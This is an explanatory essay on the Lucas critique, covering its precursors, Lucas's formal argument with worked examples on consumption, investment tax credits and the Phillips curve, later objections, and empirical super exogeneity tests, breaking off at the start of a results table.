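# The Lucas Critique: Why Behavior Measured in One Environment Shifts When the Environment Changes

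## What is the Lucas critique, and where did it come from?

The Lucas critique is the argument that economists can't safely use a relationship estimated from people's behavior under one economic policy to predict what will happen under another, because those people were responding to the old policy and will respond differently to the new one. Robert Lucas made the argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), where he directed it at the large statistical models that American economists then used to compare policies.

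The United States government keeps much of its gold at Fort Knox, which has never been robbed. An analyst who looked only at the historical record would find that robberies do not vary with spending on guards, because there have been none, and might advise the government to save the money. That would be terrible advice even though the record is accurate. Thieves stay away because of the guards, and they would reconsider if the guards left. Another fifty years of the same record would not help, since the guards would have been there throughout. The analyst needs some account of what the thieves want, what they can do, and how they judge their chances. In Lucas's version, households and firms correspond to the thieves, and government policy corresponds to the guards.

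### The models and the trade-off

A macroeconometric model of the 1960s was a system of equations meant to describe a whole national economy. One equation related household spending to income, another related firms' investment to sales, taxes and the cost of borrowing, and others related wages and prices to unemployment. Economists took the form of each equation from theory, one sector at a time, and estimated its coefficients from national statistics. The aim of using such models to guide policy dates back at least to *The Use of Econometric Models as a Guide to Economic Policy* (Klein, 1947), a paper by one of their main builders.

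To compare two policies with a model of this kind, an analyst wrote down a path of future values for the things the government controls, such as tax rates or the money supply, and ran the equations forward with those values. The analyst then did the same with a different path and compared results such as average inflation and average unemployment. The central assumption was that the coefficients stayed the same in both runs. Lucas pointed out that if the coefficients really were fixed, a model that forecast the next few quarters well would also be a reliable guide to the long-run effects of policies nobody had tried.

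The most politically important result concerned the Phillips curve. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published a study of British data from 1861 to 1957, which found that wages tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Two years later Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow brought the relation into American policy debate, replacing wage growth with price inflation. It began to seem that a government could lower unemployment by accepting somewhat higher inflation. Simulations of the big models under a range of hypothetical policies seemed to confirm this, producing a "long-run Phillips curve" that also sloped downward.

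Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps, writing separately in the late 1960s, expected the trade-off to vanish if a government exploited it. Suppose the central bank pushes up spending, and prices start to rise at 6 percent a year when everyone had expected 2. A manufacturer sees the price of its product rising, attributes part of the rise to stronger demand, and expands. A job seeker sees a better money wage, does not yet know that groceries will cost more too, and accepts an offer that would otherwise have been too low. Unemployment falls because people have mistaken a general rise in prices for an improvement in their own price or wage. After some years at 6 percent, people come to expect it. Workers ask for wage increases to match, firms no longer mistake a 6 percent price rise for stronger demand, and employment returns to where it started while inflation stays high. To hold unemployment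 down, the central bank would have to keep inflation above what people expect, which means raising it again and again.

This argument rests on an old theory. If all prices and wages double together, nobody's goods or labor become more valuable relative to anything else, so nobody has a reason to produce more. Friedman called the level to which unemployment returns the "natural rate". On this account, the curve in the historical data was real, but it described the behavior of people who had no reason to expect sustained inflation, and it would shift once they had such a reason.

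Economists used the major models to test the claim that permanent inflation leaves average unemployment unchanged, and the results uniformly contradicted it. Lucas thought these tests were irrelevant because the simulations held the wage and price equations fixed while inflation rose, and the dispute was about whether those equations would stay fixed.

### The vocabulary

The argument is easier to state exactly with a few terms, all of which recur below.

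- A *policy regime* is the standing rule by which a government or central bank sets its instruments, as distinct from a single action under that rule. "Raise interest rates whenever inflation exceeds 2 percent" is a regime; last month's rate rise is an action.
- A *decision rule* is the mapping from what an agent observes to what it does. A household that spends most of any pay rise it believes to be permanent, and saves most of any windfall, is following one.
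- A *reduced-form relation* is a statistical relation between observed variables, estimated without separating preferences, constraints and expectations. The correlation between this year's income and this year's spending is an example, since it mixes how patient households are with how long they expect their income to last.
- A *structural parameter* is a quantity that keeps its value under a stated class of changes. A household's patience may be structural with respect to changes in the tax code, though perhaps not with respect to the birth of a child.
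- *Rational expectations* is the assumption that agents' forecasts match the true probabilities of the process they face. If the government grants a tax rebate in one year out of five, at random, households put the chance of a rebate next year at one in five.

A household with rational expectations, like the one in the last example, will still often be wrong about next year. It only avoids errors that it could have corrected from the pattern of past rebates. John Muth introduced the term "rational expectations" in 1961, and Lucas adopted it.

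The critique is that reduced-form relations depend on decision rules, which depend on agents' expectations, which in turn depend on the policy regime. A change of regime therefore changes the relation that the economist estimated. The economist can hope to carry only the structural parameters over to the new regime, provided that they are structural with respect to that particular change.

### Who said it before

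Lucas wrote that nearly everything in his essay was already implicit in the work of Friedman, Muth and, earlier still, Frank Knight, and that the founders of econometrics had anticipated most of his criticisms.

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the Chicago economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people can attach probabilities to what may happen, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Lucas did not use this distinction explicitly, but the historian Nic Johnson thinks it helps explain him. On Johnson's reading in *Expecting Robert Lucas* (2024), people face a risk when the government follows a known rule. They can plan for each contingency, and an economist can work out those plans. If the government acts on whim, people cannot plan this way, and the economist cannot predict their behavior.

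The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch approached the problem through statistics. In the late 1930s, Jan Tinbergen estimated a large set of business-cycle equations for the League of Nations. Frisch wrote a memorandum on them in 1938, reprinted in Hendry and Morgan (1995), *Autonomy of Economic Relations*. He called Tinbergen's work perhaps the most important single step in business-cycle analysis in recent years, but denied that it tested any theory of the business cycle. Tinbergen had more or less assumed that the relations he got by fitting curves to data were the same ones that appear in theory, and Frisch thought nobody had yet properly examined the link between the two. Frisch wanted economic relations to have a property he called "autonomy". A participant in the *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* later explained that a feature of the economy, such as a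 parameter, is autonomous if it stays the same when other things change.

Frisch's compatriot Trygve Haavelmo developed this into a full doctrine in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). Economists widely regard it as the foundation document of modern econometrics, according to Hoover's *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought* (2012). Haavelmo used the example of a car. If a driver on a flat, dry road records how far down the accelerator is and how fast the car goes, the records will show a very accurate relation, good enough for driving at a chosen speed. But the relation doesn't explain how the engine works, and it may fail as soon as any working part changes. Such a relation has little autonomy because it holds only as long as many other relations hold too. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have a lot of autonomy because they describe how one part works whatever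 happens to the others.

Haavelmo also argued that autonomy comes in degrees and is relative to a class of possible changes, so it makes no sense to call a relation stable without saying which changes it is stable under. He distinguished autonomy from persistence. A relation can hold for decades merely because nothing happened to upset it, and in that case its long record is no evidence of how it would fare under a change that has not yet occurred. One of his examples was a policy change in the interest rate at which banks lend. A comment in the record of the same *Study week* applies the idea to prediction, saying that the link between past data and "a new economic regime" may be the value of a parameter rather than the average of one observed variable given another.

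By the late 1940s the point was familiar at the Cowles Commission, a research group then at the University of Chicago that did much to create econometrics. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, traces the everyday use of "structural" and "policy invariant" parameters to the commission's work. One of its members, Tjalling Koopmans, wrote in 1947 that a regularity no one has traced to underlying behavior, institutions and technology is "an instrument of unknown reliability" (quoted on the blog Uneasy Money). He added that it is no help at all in judging the probable effects of a policy. Jacob Marschak, also of Cowles, argued in 1953 that how much a decision-maker needs to know depends on the decision. A firm whose tax rate will stay the same can choose its output from the past relation between output and profit. If the tax is about to change for the first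 time, the firm also needs to know the demand and cost conditions behind that relation.

### What Lucas added

The critique is named after Lucas rather than Haavelmo or Marschak probably because he had a different view of what changes when policy does. When Haavelmo described a change of structure, he replaced one equation in a system and kept the others. A new tax law, for example, would change the tax equation but not the equations for spending and investment. Lucas argued that the policy equation can't be replaced by itself, because households and firms choose their decision rules with future policy in mind. A new regime therefore changes the spending and investment equations too, and does so systematically. He reduced the argument to a syllogism: econometric models consist of agents' optimal decision rules; those rules vary with the environment that agents have to forecast; so any change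 of policy alters the models.

Better statistics would therefore not fix the procedure. The earlier warnings were largely about mistaking a fitted curve for the true relation. Lucas was willing to assume that the economist had found the exact true relation, but he argued that it would stop being true once the policy changed. This also let him praise the models as forecasting tools, which he did at some length. They could track the economy well from quarter to quarter under a given policy regime and still be useless for choosing between regimes.

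Lucas also showed how to predict the effects of a policy change. If agents have rational expectations and policy follows a known rule, an economist can in principle calculate agents' new decision rules instead of just warning that the old ones will fail. Lucas did this in simple models of consumption, investment and the Phillips curve. He argued that economists can compare policy rules this way, but not arbitrary sequences of unannounced decisions, because no one can tell how people will interpret those. He claimed only that outsiders can predict people's responses when both share a view of what is coming, not that people instantly see through whatever a government does.

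Lucas was less modest about this in private than in print. Johnson quotes a July 1973 letter in which Lucas told the economist Robert Barro that the implications of rational expectations for econometric work were "much more revolutionary than is generally appreciated". Both descriptions seem fair, because the warning was decades old but the method of calculating what would replace the old relation was new. However, neither the warning nor the syllogism gives the size of the shift, and even a systematic shift can be too small to matter.

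Two laws from the same decade sound similar to the Lucas critique. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more an indicator counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it. Both concern a measure that has become a target, as when a school under pressure over test scores drills its pupils for the test. Lucas's argument applies even when there is no target and no one is gaming a measure. A household that saves a temporary tax cut and spends a permanent one does so because its decision rule depends on the policy regime. The distinction is not sharp, since Goodhart had monetary statistics in mind, and a central bank that steers by them may face both problems at once.

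Developers who test an AI agent among a fixed set of other agents face the same question of whether it will still behave as measured once the other agents start to respond to it.

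## How does Lucas's argument work, step by step?

Lucas put the argument into equations, and he began with the procedure he meant to attack. It describes an economy by a list of numbers y, which might include output, prices and the stock of machinery. Another list, x, holds whatever comes from outside the system, including the tax rates and money growth that the government controls. Random shocks ε make up the rest. The model then produces next year's economy from this year's:

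next y = F(y, x, θ, ε)

Economists choose the general form F in advance and use data to estimate the numbers θ, such as the share of an extra dollar of income that households spend. To compare policies, an analyst changes x and keeps θ at its estimated value. The procedure puts no restriction on x. A tax rate could stay constant or double every four years, and the analyst would use the same θ in both cases.

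But θ reflects people's choices, and most of those choices depend on what they expect in the future. A firm that buys a machine needs some view of taxes and prices over the machine's life. If future taxes could follow any path, the firm's problem does not contain enough information to have a best investment plan. Lucas called such a problem "simply not well formulated", except in trivial cases where people can ignore the future. So if firms followed a stable investment rule in the years that supplied the data, they must have had some view of how taxes would behave, and that view is built into θ. An analyst who changes the behavior of taxes but keeps θ fixed is assuming that firms will still expect taxes to behave as before.

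Another architect of rational expectations, Sargent (1980), in *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics*, gave an investment equation that makes the point compactly. In his equation, an industry's capital stock depends on last year's capital and on all the tax rates that firms expect from now on, with distant years counting for less. Suppose that each year counts g times as much as the year before it, where g is less than 1. Suppose also that a fraction ρ of any tax change carries over to the following year, and that firms know this. A one-point rise in today's tax rate then lowers the capital stock by

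a(1 + gρ + g²ρ² + …) = a / (1 − gρ)

where a is the effect of this year's tax taken alone. An economist who relates capital to the current tax rate will estimate this number, and it will look like a fact about firms. It is partly a fact about the tax authority, since ρ describes how long tax changes last. With g = 0.9, the number is a when tax changes last a single year, and about 5.3a when nine-tenths of each change carries over.

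Lucas therefore replaced the standard model with two equations:

x = G(y, λ, η)

next y = F(y, x, θ(λ), ε)

The top equation is the policy regime. It sets taxes or money growth according to the state of the economy, with parameters λ and some randomness η. The bottom equation is the old model, except that θ is now a function of λ. In the tax example, λ is ρ and θ(λ) is a/(1 − gρ). A change in λ alters both the path of taxes and how firms respond to taxes. The conventional simulation includes only the first effect. To include the second, an economist has to know the function θ(λ), but data from a single regime give its value at only one λ.

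### A permanent rise in income

Consumption is the easiest of the three worked examples in the paper. (Several symbols from here on differ from the originals, because Lucas used some letters for more than one thing.) He adopted Milton Friedman's theory that households spend a fixed fraction k of their "permanent income", meaning the constant yearly flow that is worth as much as the income they expect to receive. If a dollar next year is worth d dollars today, permanent income is

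(1 − d) × (income now + d × expected income next year + d² × expected income the year after + …)

Households therefore have to forecast. Suppose that their income moves for two reasons. Some changes last, like a promotion, and others vanish the next year, like a bonus, but the household sees only the total. John Muth had shown that the best forecast for every future year is then a weighted average of present and past incomes, in which each year back gets m times the weight of the year after it. If most changes are fleeting, m is close to 1, because a single year's income is a poor guide to the future. With this forecast in place of expected income, the theory becomes an equation that an economist can estimate:

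consumption = k × [(1 − d) × income now + d(1 − m) × (income now + m × last year's income + m² × income the year before + …)]

An economist who watches such a household for decades will find that the equation fits well, and could discover it by trial and error without knowing the theory.

Now the government announces that it will pay the household an extra dollar every year for good. Permanent income rises by a dollar, so consumption rises by k at once. The old equation has no place for the announcement and treats the dollar like any other. In the first year, only current income has changed, so the equation predicts a rise of k times

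(1 − d) + d(1 − m) = 1 − dm

With d = 0.95 and m = 0.6, this is 1 − 0.57 = 0.43, so the old equation gives 43 percent of the true first-period effect. In the second year, the extra dollar also appears in last year's income, and the figure rises to 66 percent. By the fifth year it is 93 percent.

Lucas showed that the method can fail even for long-run questions. Suppose the supplement grows by 2 percent a year and the household knows it. The household takes the coming growth into account and raises consumption by about 1.61k for each dollar it currently receives. The old equation averages over the smaller supplements of earlier years, so its prediction settles at about 0.97k and stays at 60 percent of the true effect. A supplement that everyone knows will last one year produces the opposite error. The household raises its spending by 0.05k, but the equation predicts 0.43k, more than eight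 times the true effect.

The figure of 0.43 is the right response for someone who cannot tell whether an extra dollar will last, given the past mix of lasting and temporary changes. Once an announcement makes clear whether the dollar will last, the right response is higher if it will and lower if it won't.

Policy can also change m. Suppose the government adds a random amount to income each year, positive or negative and zero on average, and people know it. Any one year's income then predicts future income less well, so households put more weight on earlier years. If the payments double the variance of the fleeting part of income, m rises from 0.6 to about 0.70 under Muth's formula, and the response to an unexplained dollar falls from 0.43k to 0.34k. The old equation still predicts average consumption correctly, but it permanently mispredicts how much consumption varies.

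All of this assumes that people know about the policy. The econometrician Franklin Fisher had pointed out that a government may fool everyone some of the time, even if it cannot do so all of the time. Lucas granted this but thought it did not justify using the old equation, because nobody can say how people will revise their plans when a government tries to deceive them. His objection seems too strong for small surprises. A household that receives an unannounced dollar, and cannot distinguish it from ordinary income, will raise consumption by exactly the 0.43k that the old equation predicts. The equation fails when people learn something about their future income that they could not have worked out from their past income.

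### A tax credit that comes and goes

An investment tax credit refunds part of the price of new machinery. Governments have used it to fight recessions by getting firms to buy now instead of later, which requires firms to believe that the credit is temporary. In 1967 Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson published estimates of how such tax measures affect investment. Lucas considered their work an example of conventional forecasting at its best, but their method treated every tax change as permanent.

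To see why this matters, consider what it costs a firm to have a machine for one year. The machine's price is 1 and the credit is C, so the firm pays 1 − C. With interest at rate r, that comes to (1 + r)(1 − C) by next year. A fraction δ of the machine wears out in the meantime. The remaining 1 − δ is worth 1 − C′ per unit, where C′ is next year's credit, because nobody will pay more for used machinery than new machinery costs after the credit. Leaving aside the tax on profits, which scales the effects below by the same factor, the cost for the year is

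(1 + r)(1 − C) − (1 − δ)(1 − expected C′) = r + δ − (1 + r)C + (1 − δ) × expected C′

A credit available today lowers this cost, but a credit that firms expect next year raises the cost today, because the future credit will reduce the resale value of any machine they buy now. In the model, the capital stock that firms want falls in a straight line as the cost rises, so one can compare the effects of two credits by comparing how much each changes the cost.

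If firms regard the credit as permanent, C′ equals C and the cost falls by (r + δ)C. This is 0.29C with r = 0.14 and δ = 0.15, the annual figures Lucas took from Hall and Jorgenson.

He then imagined a credit that switches on and off at random, with probabilities that everyone knows. If the credit is on this year, it stays on next year with probability p. If it is off, it comes on next year with probability q. Firms therefore expect a credit of pC next year when it is on and qC when it is off, and a switch from off to on lowers the cost by

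[1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)] × C

Dividing by (r + δ)C gives the ratio of the true effect to the conventional forecast.

| How the credit behaves | p | q | True effect ÷ conventional forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never granted, but permanent once granted | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Granted for one year, with no other credit expected | 0 | 0 | 3.9 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one | 0 | 0.2 | 4.5 |
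| On every other year | 0 | 1 | 6.9 |

Lucas calculated every row except the one for a one-year credit that nobody expects to return, which follows from the same formula. He rounded the ratio for the frequent, brief credit to 7. The row he left out separates two reasons for the large ratios. Firms rush to buy because the credit is about to end, and that alone makes the effect 3.9 times the conventional forecast. The rest comes from firms that delay investment while the credit is off, hoping it will return, so investment starts from a lower level when it does.

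For this reason, as Lucas pointed out, the ratio does not measure the effect of introducing the scheme in an economy that never had a credit. The formula also gives that effect. A credit that is off for five years and on for one is on a sixth of the time, and it raises the average capital stock that firms want by exactly a sixth as much as a permanent credit would. The on-off credit is very good at moving investment from one year to another, which is what a government in a recession wants, but it does not raise the average capital stock by more than that sixth.

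The 4.5 ratio is based on the assumption that firms reach the capital stock they want within one year. Lucas expected a more realistic delay to shrink the ratio somewhat, though he still thought the true stimulus could be several times the conventional estimate. The probabilities are also assumptions. To evaluate the American credit of 1962, an economist would have to know what rule firms thought Congress was following, and the credit was so new that there was little evidence from which to infer it. The ratio shows that expectations can matter a great deal for this kind of policy, but it does not measure what happened in 1962.

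### Inflation and output

The third example is the Phillips curve. Producers mistake changes in the general price level for changes in relative prices, which creates a trade-off between inflation and unemployment that disappears when a government relies on it. Lucas derived the slope of that trade-off from what producers know.

Producers sell in many separate markets. Measure prices and output in logarithms, so that small differences are percentages. The price p in any one market is the sum of the general price level P and a local part z. The local part averages zero and has variance τ². On the basis of past information, producers expect the general level to be P̄, and it varies around that value with variance σ². A producer would like to make more when local conditions are good, but not when all prices have risen together. The producer sees only p and has to guess how much of any surprise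 is local. If both parts follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the best guess is a fixed share:

estimated z = s(p − P̄), where s = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

Suppose that producers raise output by β percent for each percent by which they think their relative price has risen. Output in each market then exceeds its normal level by sβ(p − P̄). Across a large number of markets the local parts cancel, which leaves

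output = normal output + sβ(P − P̄)

The slope of the trade-off is sβ. Lucas expected β to be fairly stable, since it depends on things like how easily firms can store goods and how willing people are to work more this year and less next year. He also saw no reason for τ² to change with policies that affect total spending. But σ² would change, because erratic policy makes the general price level harder to predict. With τ² = 1, raising σ² from 1 to 9 cuts s from 0.5 to 0.1. If β is 1, an unexpected 4 percent rise in the general price level adds 2 percent to output when σ² is 1, but only 0.4 percent when σ² is 9. A government that keeps trying to raise output through surprises therefore raises σ² and weakens the effect of each surprise.

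Inflation that everyone expects does nothing at all. Suppose prices rise by π percent a year on average, with unpredictable variation around that. Then P̄ is last year's price level plus π, and the equation becomes

output = normal output + sβ × (inflation − π)

Suppose s is 0.5, β is 1 and π is 2. An economist who fits a line to the data will find that output equals normal output minus 1, plus half of inflation. The fit will be stable as long as the regime lasts. According to this line, inflation of 6 percent would keep output 2 percent above normal year after year. But once people expect 6 percent, π is 6, the constant changes from −1 to −3, and output returns to normal. In this example, the policy parameters λ are π and σ², and the estimated numbers θ(λ) are a slope of βτ²/(σ² + τ²) and a constant of −π times that slope.

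The same model explains why simulations with the big econometric models kept showing a long-run trade-off. Suppose that a fraction ρ of each year's inflation carries over into the next, and that producers know it. They react only to inflation they did not foresee, so a regression will give a coefficient of sβ on current inflation and −sβρ on last year's. Economists conventionally calculated the long-run trade-off by adding these coefficients, which gives sβ(1 − ρ). With sβ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, the sum is 0.1, so each extra point of permanent inflation appears to raise output by 0.1 percent, although the true gain in the model is zero. Economists who ran this test were measuring how persistent inflation had been under the old regime, but they took the result to show what a new regime could achieve.

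In *Critique and consequence*, Sargent (2024) has since added a fourth example, about money creation and inflation. How the two influence each other at different dates depends on one's theory of how the government makes policy.

### Why good forecasts are no evidence

Two economists could both fit the line from the last example, with a constant of −1 and a slope of 0.5, and interpret it differently. One thinks the line is a fixed feature of the economy, while the other thinks the constant is −1 only because people expect 2 percent inflation. As long as the regime lasts, they will make the same forecasts and the same errors. They disagree only about what would happen under a different regime, so no one can tell which of them is right from the old regime's forecasting record, however long it is.

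Sargent made the same point with American football. A team gets four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards. If it is still short on fourth down and deep in its own half, it usually kicks the ball away. Someone who knows nothing about football could see from the Houston Oilers' records that they nearly always kick on fourth down in their own territory, and correctly predict that they will do so next week against a team they have never met. If the league then gave teams six downs instead of four, the records would be as accurate as before, but anyone who understands the game would know that Houston would stop kicking on fourth down.

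Forecasting success would count as evidence if θ were fixed, but Lucas noticed that forecasters did not treat it as fixed. A fixed θ would make old data as informative as new, yet forecasters rarely used the annual figures for 1929 to 1946, which were easy to get. They also kept re-estimating their equations. When an equation's forecasts had been too high or too low for several quarters in a row, they adjusted its constant by the average error. These adjustments explained why the actual forecasts from the Wharton model, a leading model of the time, were better than forecasts from its published equations.

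Lucas did not object to any of this, since it makes sense if the parameters are moving. He borrowed a model from Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott in which θ takes a small random step every period, which is called *parameter drift*. A forecast for the next quarter is affected by only one step. A forecast 100 quarters ahead is affected by 100, so the variance from this source is 100 times as large and the typical error ten times as large. The variance grows without limit as the horizon lengthens. Forecasters can therefore make consistently good short-term forecasts and still know almost nothing about the long-run effects of a policy.

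Random drift alone was not the full critique, since it might just have meant that the models were young and would settle down. Lucas said he would not be sorry if that turned out to be true. He doubted it because some of the drift must come from people adapting their decision rules to changes in policy, though some has other causes, such as new technology. People usually adapt slowly, so a forecaster who corrects for recent errors can keep up. But correcting for a shift after it has begun does not help predict how far behavior would shift under an untried policy.

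Lucas objected to ignoring the long run and choosing policies for their expected results over the next few quarters, for two reasons. First, some policies change behavior immediately. If the government imposes an income tax surcharge and says it is temporary, households mostly keep up their spending and save less, so the share of after-tax income they spend jumps in the first quarter. Second, even when behavior changes slowly, the harm that eventually results still matters. Phillips curves estimated from earlier data were roughly accurate for the early phase of the inflation under way when he wrote, but they did not predict the unfavorable shift in the curve that followed.

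### Does the syllogism hold?

Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues object in *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* that the syllogism at the end of Lucas's paper has led many economists to treat the critique as pure logic. The Keynesian economists whose models Lucas criticized mostly accepted his reasoning but disputed how much it mattered in practice. Both premises of the syllogism and its conclusion need some qualification.

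Lucas's argument assumes that models consist of optimal decision rules. But some equations in a large model do not describe choices, such as the one that adds up the parts of national income, and people may rely on rules of thumb instead of optimizing. The critique can still apply despite these exceptions. *Adaptive Expectations, Underparameterization and the Lucas Critique* examines people who forecast by adjusting their last forecast by a fixed fraction of its error, using a fraction that suits the conditions they face. Under a range of conditions, the best fraction depends on monetary policy, so the critique applies. Under others, small changes in policy leave the fraction unchanged, and the critique does not apply. The argument therefore requires only that people's rules respond to policy in some way, and full rationality is one of several reasons they might.

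The premise that decision rules vary with policy holds only for policies that matter to the person deciding. Edmond Malinvaud, one of the older Keynesians whom Goutsmedt and colleagues discuss, argued that people take account of a policy change only when it affects them directly. Even then, they may be unable to act on it. A household with no savings and no access to credit will spend an extra dollar of income whether the increase is temporary or permanent. Its decision rule depends on its immediate need for cash, so announcements about next year's income will not change that rule.

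The paper's own examples show that the conclusion is too strong when it refers to "any change in policy". The conventional forecast is exactly right for a tax credit that firms believe to be permanent. A rise in expected inflation changes the constant of the Phillips curve but not its slope. Random supplements to income do not affect the forecast of average consumption. The premises therefore support a weaker conclusion, that a change in policy can alter some of the estimated numbers, by an amount that one has to work out in each case.

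Lucas later came close to accepting this. According to Sergi's *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, Lucas and Thomas Sargent wrote in 1979 that whether a particular model is structural is an empirical question, not a theoretical one. But Lucas also thought there was already enough evidence. When the economist Stanley Fischer complained that no one had demonstrated the critique's practical importance, Lucas replied in a 1981 letter that there was a "mountain of evidence". Fischer answered that these were "examples, not empirical demonstrations", as Goutsmedt and colleagues report from the correspondence. Sergi notes that Lucas counted the three worked examples of 1976 as empirical evidence. Fischer had the stronger argument about those three. They prove that the conventional method can be badly wrong, but their numbers follow from assumed values of m, p, q and σ², and the 1976 paper did not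 check them against behavior before and after an actual change of regime.

### The rule has to be understood

In each of the worked examples, people know the new regime. The household knows that its supplement is permanent, firms know p and q, and producers know π and σ². Lucas thought an economist can hope to calculate the new θ(λ) only when people have this knowledge. If a government changes policy through a series of unexplained decisions, people find out gradually, and at first may notice only that things have become less predictable.

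In the Phillips curve example, suppose the central bank raises average inflation from 2 to 6 percent without telling anyone. If the slope is 0.5, output at first rises by 2 percent, as the old equation predicts, then returns to normal once producers learn that average inflation is higher. An economist who knows the whole model can work out the initial rise and the eventual return to normal, but not how long the return takes or what path output follows, because the model doesn't specify how quickly people learn.

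Lucas concluded that governments have to tell citizens their plans if they want to predict how citizens will respond, and he remarked that this fitted well with a preference for democratic decisions. He accepted that capable officials using their own judgment might do better than any fixed rule, but he thought no one could establish this from data, because rules are the only policies that economists can compare quantitatively.

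The critique also applies to this remedy. The calculations assume that people were certain of the old regime before the change and are certain of the new one afterwards. But if governments do change regimes, sensible people will expect further changes and try to forecast them. Treating λ as something an economist can set at will then repeats the mistake of treating x that way. Ljungqvist (2018) explains in *Lucas Critique* that Sargent recognized this problem. Suppose an economist estimates a model on the assumption that people took the existing policy for granted, and then uses it to recommend a better one. If governments tend to follow such advice, people with rational expectations would already have been anticipating the change during the years used for the estimates, so the model was wrong from the start.

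Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon raised the same objection to the whole method of policy evaluation that Lucas and Sargent recommended. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, traces the inconsistency to a confusion between counterfactuals and forecasts. The ratio of 4.5 for the on-off tax credit is a counterfactual because it describes firms in an economy where the credit has always come and gone according to known probabilities. A forecast would describe what firms would do in the first year after Congress adopted such a scheme, and it would depend heavily on whether they believed Congress would stick to it.

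## Did measured behavior shift when economic policy changed?

Lucas proved that a change of policy regime can alter the relations economists estimate, and few economists disputed this. But Fischer complained that Lucas had given examples instead of demonstrations. Only data can show whether actual changes of regime have altered these relations by enough to ruin a forecast or a policy decision.

In Sargent's investment equation, the response to a tax rise is a/(1 − gρ), where a higher ρ means that tax changes last longer. With g = 0.9, a reform that raises ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 changes the response from 1.8a to 5.3a, so predictions based on the old number will be badly wrong. A reform that raises ρ only to 0.6 changes the response to 2.2a. The critique is equally valid in both cases, but the second change is only about 20 percent, and economists seldom know a number like this that precisely.

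### The super exogeneity test

The main test of the second claim looks for a property called *super exogeneity*, a term associated with the econometricians Robert Engle and David Hendry. A variable is super exogenous for an equation if the equation's coefficients stay the same when the process that generates the variable changes. Economists need this property to use the equation for policy analysis, whereas weaker kinds of exogeneity are enough for estimation or forecasting. A typical application concerns the demand for money, meaning how much cash and bank deposits people choose to hold. It goes like this:

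1. Estimate the behavioral equation, which relates money holdings to things like income, prices and the interest rate.
2. Estimate a separate equation for each explanatory variable that policy affects, describing how it moves from quarter to quarter.
3. Look for a break in these separate equations. If the interest rate followed the same process throughout, the data contain no change of regime to learn from.
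4. If there was a break, check whether the behavioral equation changed too.

If the interest-rate process changed but the money equation did not, people apparently kept the same decision rule despite a change that could have altered it, which is evidence against the critique for that equation and that change. If both changed, the critique may explain why, but so may anything else that happened at the time, such as the introduction of a new kind of bank account.

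Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, used this test as part of a wider search for evidence. They collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper. Karimova, Simsek and Orhan (2020), in *Policy implications of the Lucas Critique empirically tested along the global financial crisis*, put the total at 513 citations for 1976 to 1990. Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015), in *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*, describe how Ericsson and Irons recorded whether each article was theoretical or empirical, and whether it discussed Lucas in substance, mentioned him in passing or assumed he was right. Ericsson and Irons also recorded any evidence the articles gave, and found virtually none that supported the critique empirically. Their subtitle, *Theory Without Measurement*, reverses the title of Koopmans's 1947 essay, which warned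 about regularities of unknown reliability.

Ericsson and Irons then applied the super exogeneity test to the demand for money in the United Kingdom and concluded that it refuted the critique in that case. They reported that many other studies had reached the same result for other macroeconomic relations. The survey is weaker evidence than the test because it shows that economists cited Lucas hundreds of times without checking whether he was right, but not whether behavior shifted. The British test does address whether behavior shifted, although only for one equation.

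A later meta-analysis, *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), found that support for the critique disappears once one discounts models with a questionable specification. It attributed the apparent support partly to how those models treated expectations. This reasoning may be circular, because on Lucas's argument a model that handles expectations badly is the kind that should fail when policy changes. Discounting such models may therefore remove the cases in which the critique matters most.

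The results are mixed. Karimova and colleagues tested U.S. money demand with quarterly data from 1990 to 2015. During the financial crisis in that period, the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, cut its main interest rate from 5.25 percent to nearly zero in little more than a year, then bought assets on a large scale. The researchers rejected super exogeneity and took this as support for Lucas. But a financial panic gives people reasons to hold more money whatever rule the central bank follows, so the crisis itself may have shifted the money demand equation.

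### Could the test have detected a shift?

Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, asked why most economists believed in the critique when the tests gave it so little support. He built an artificial economy in which households and firms respond optimally to policy, and confirmed that the critique was quantitatively important there. When he applied the super exogeneity test to data from this economy, the test could not detect the critique's effects in small samples.

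Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, ran a similar experiment that shows how weak the test can be. Their artificial economy has households that plan ahead, firms that change prices only occasionally and a central bank that follows an interest-rate rule. For each extra point of inflation, the bank eventually raises its interest rate by 0.4 points in the first period and 1.5 points in the second. This roughly matches estimates of how American policy changed around 1980, when Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve. The rule's other coefficients also change, but the households and firms stay the same, so any shift in the estimated relations comes from policy.

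They generated 82 quarters of data under the first rule and 61 under the second, about what an economist would have for the United States before and after the change. They fitted these data with the kind of equations Lucas had criticized, in which output and inflation depend on their own past values and a few other variables. They repeated this 20,000 times. They also ran simulations without a policy change and used them to set the test's false alarm rate at 5 percent.

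The standard super exogeneity test detected the shift in the output equation in 2 percent of samples and in the inflation equation in 9 percent. For output, the test reported a break less often when there was one than when there wasn't. A standard stability test detected the break in the central bank's own equation 91 percent of the time. An economist using these methods would usually have concluded that policy had changed but behavior had not, even though the economy was constructed so that behavior did change.

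The standard test has trouble detecting the change partly because it assumes the equation's errors are equally large before and after the break. In the simulations, the new policy also makes the economy less volatile, and the typical error in both behavioral equations falls by more than half. The test compares the change in coefficients with the average size of the errors, so the large errors in the first period make the change harder to detect. Lubik and Surico used two corrections for this, with the following results.

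| Change in response to inflation | Quarters before and after | Equation | Standard test | Corrected tests |
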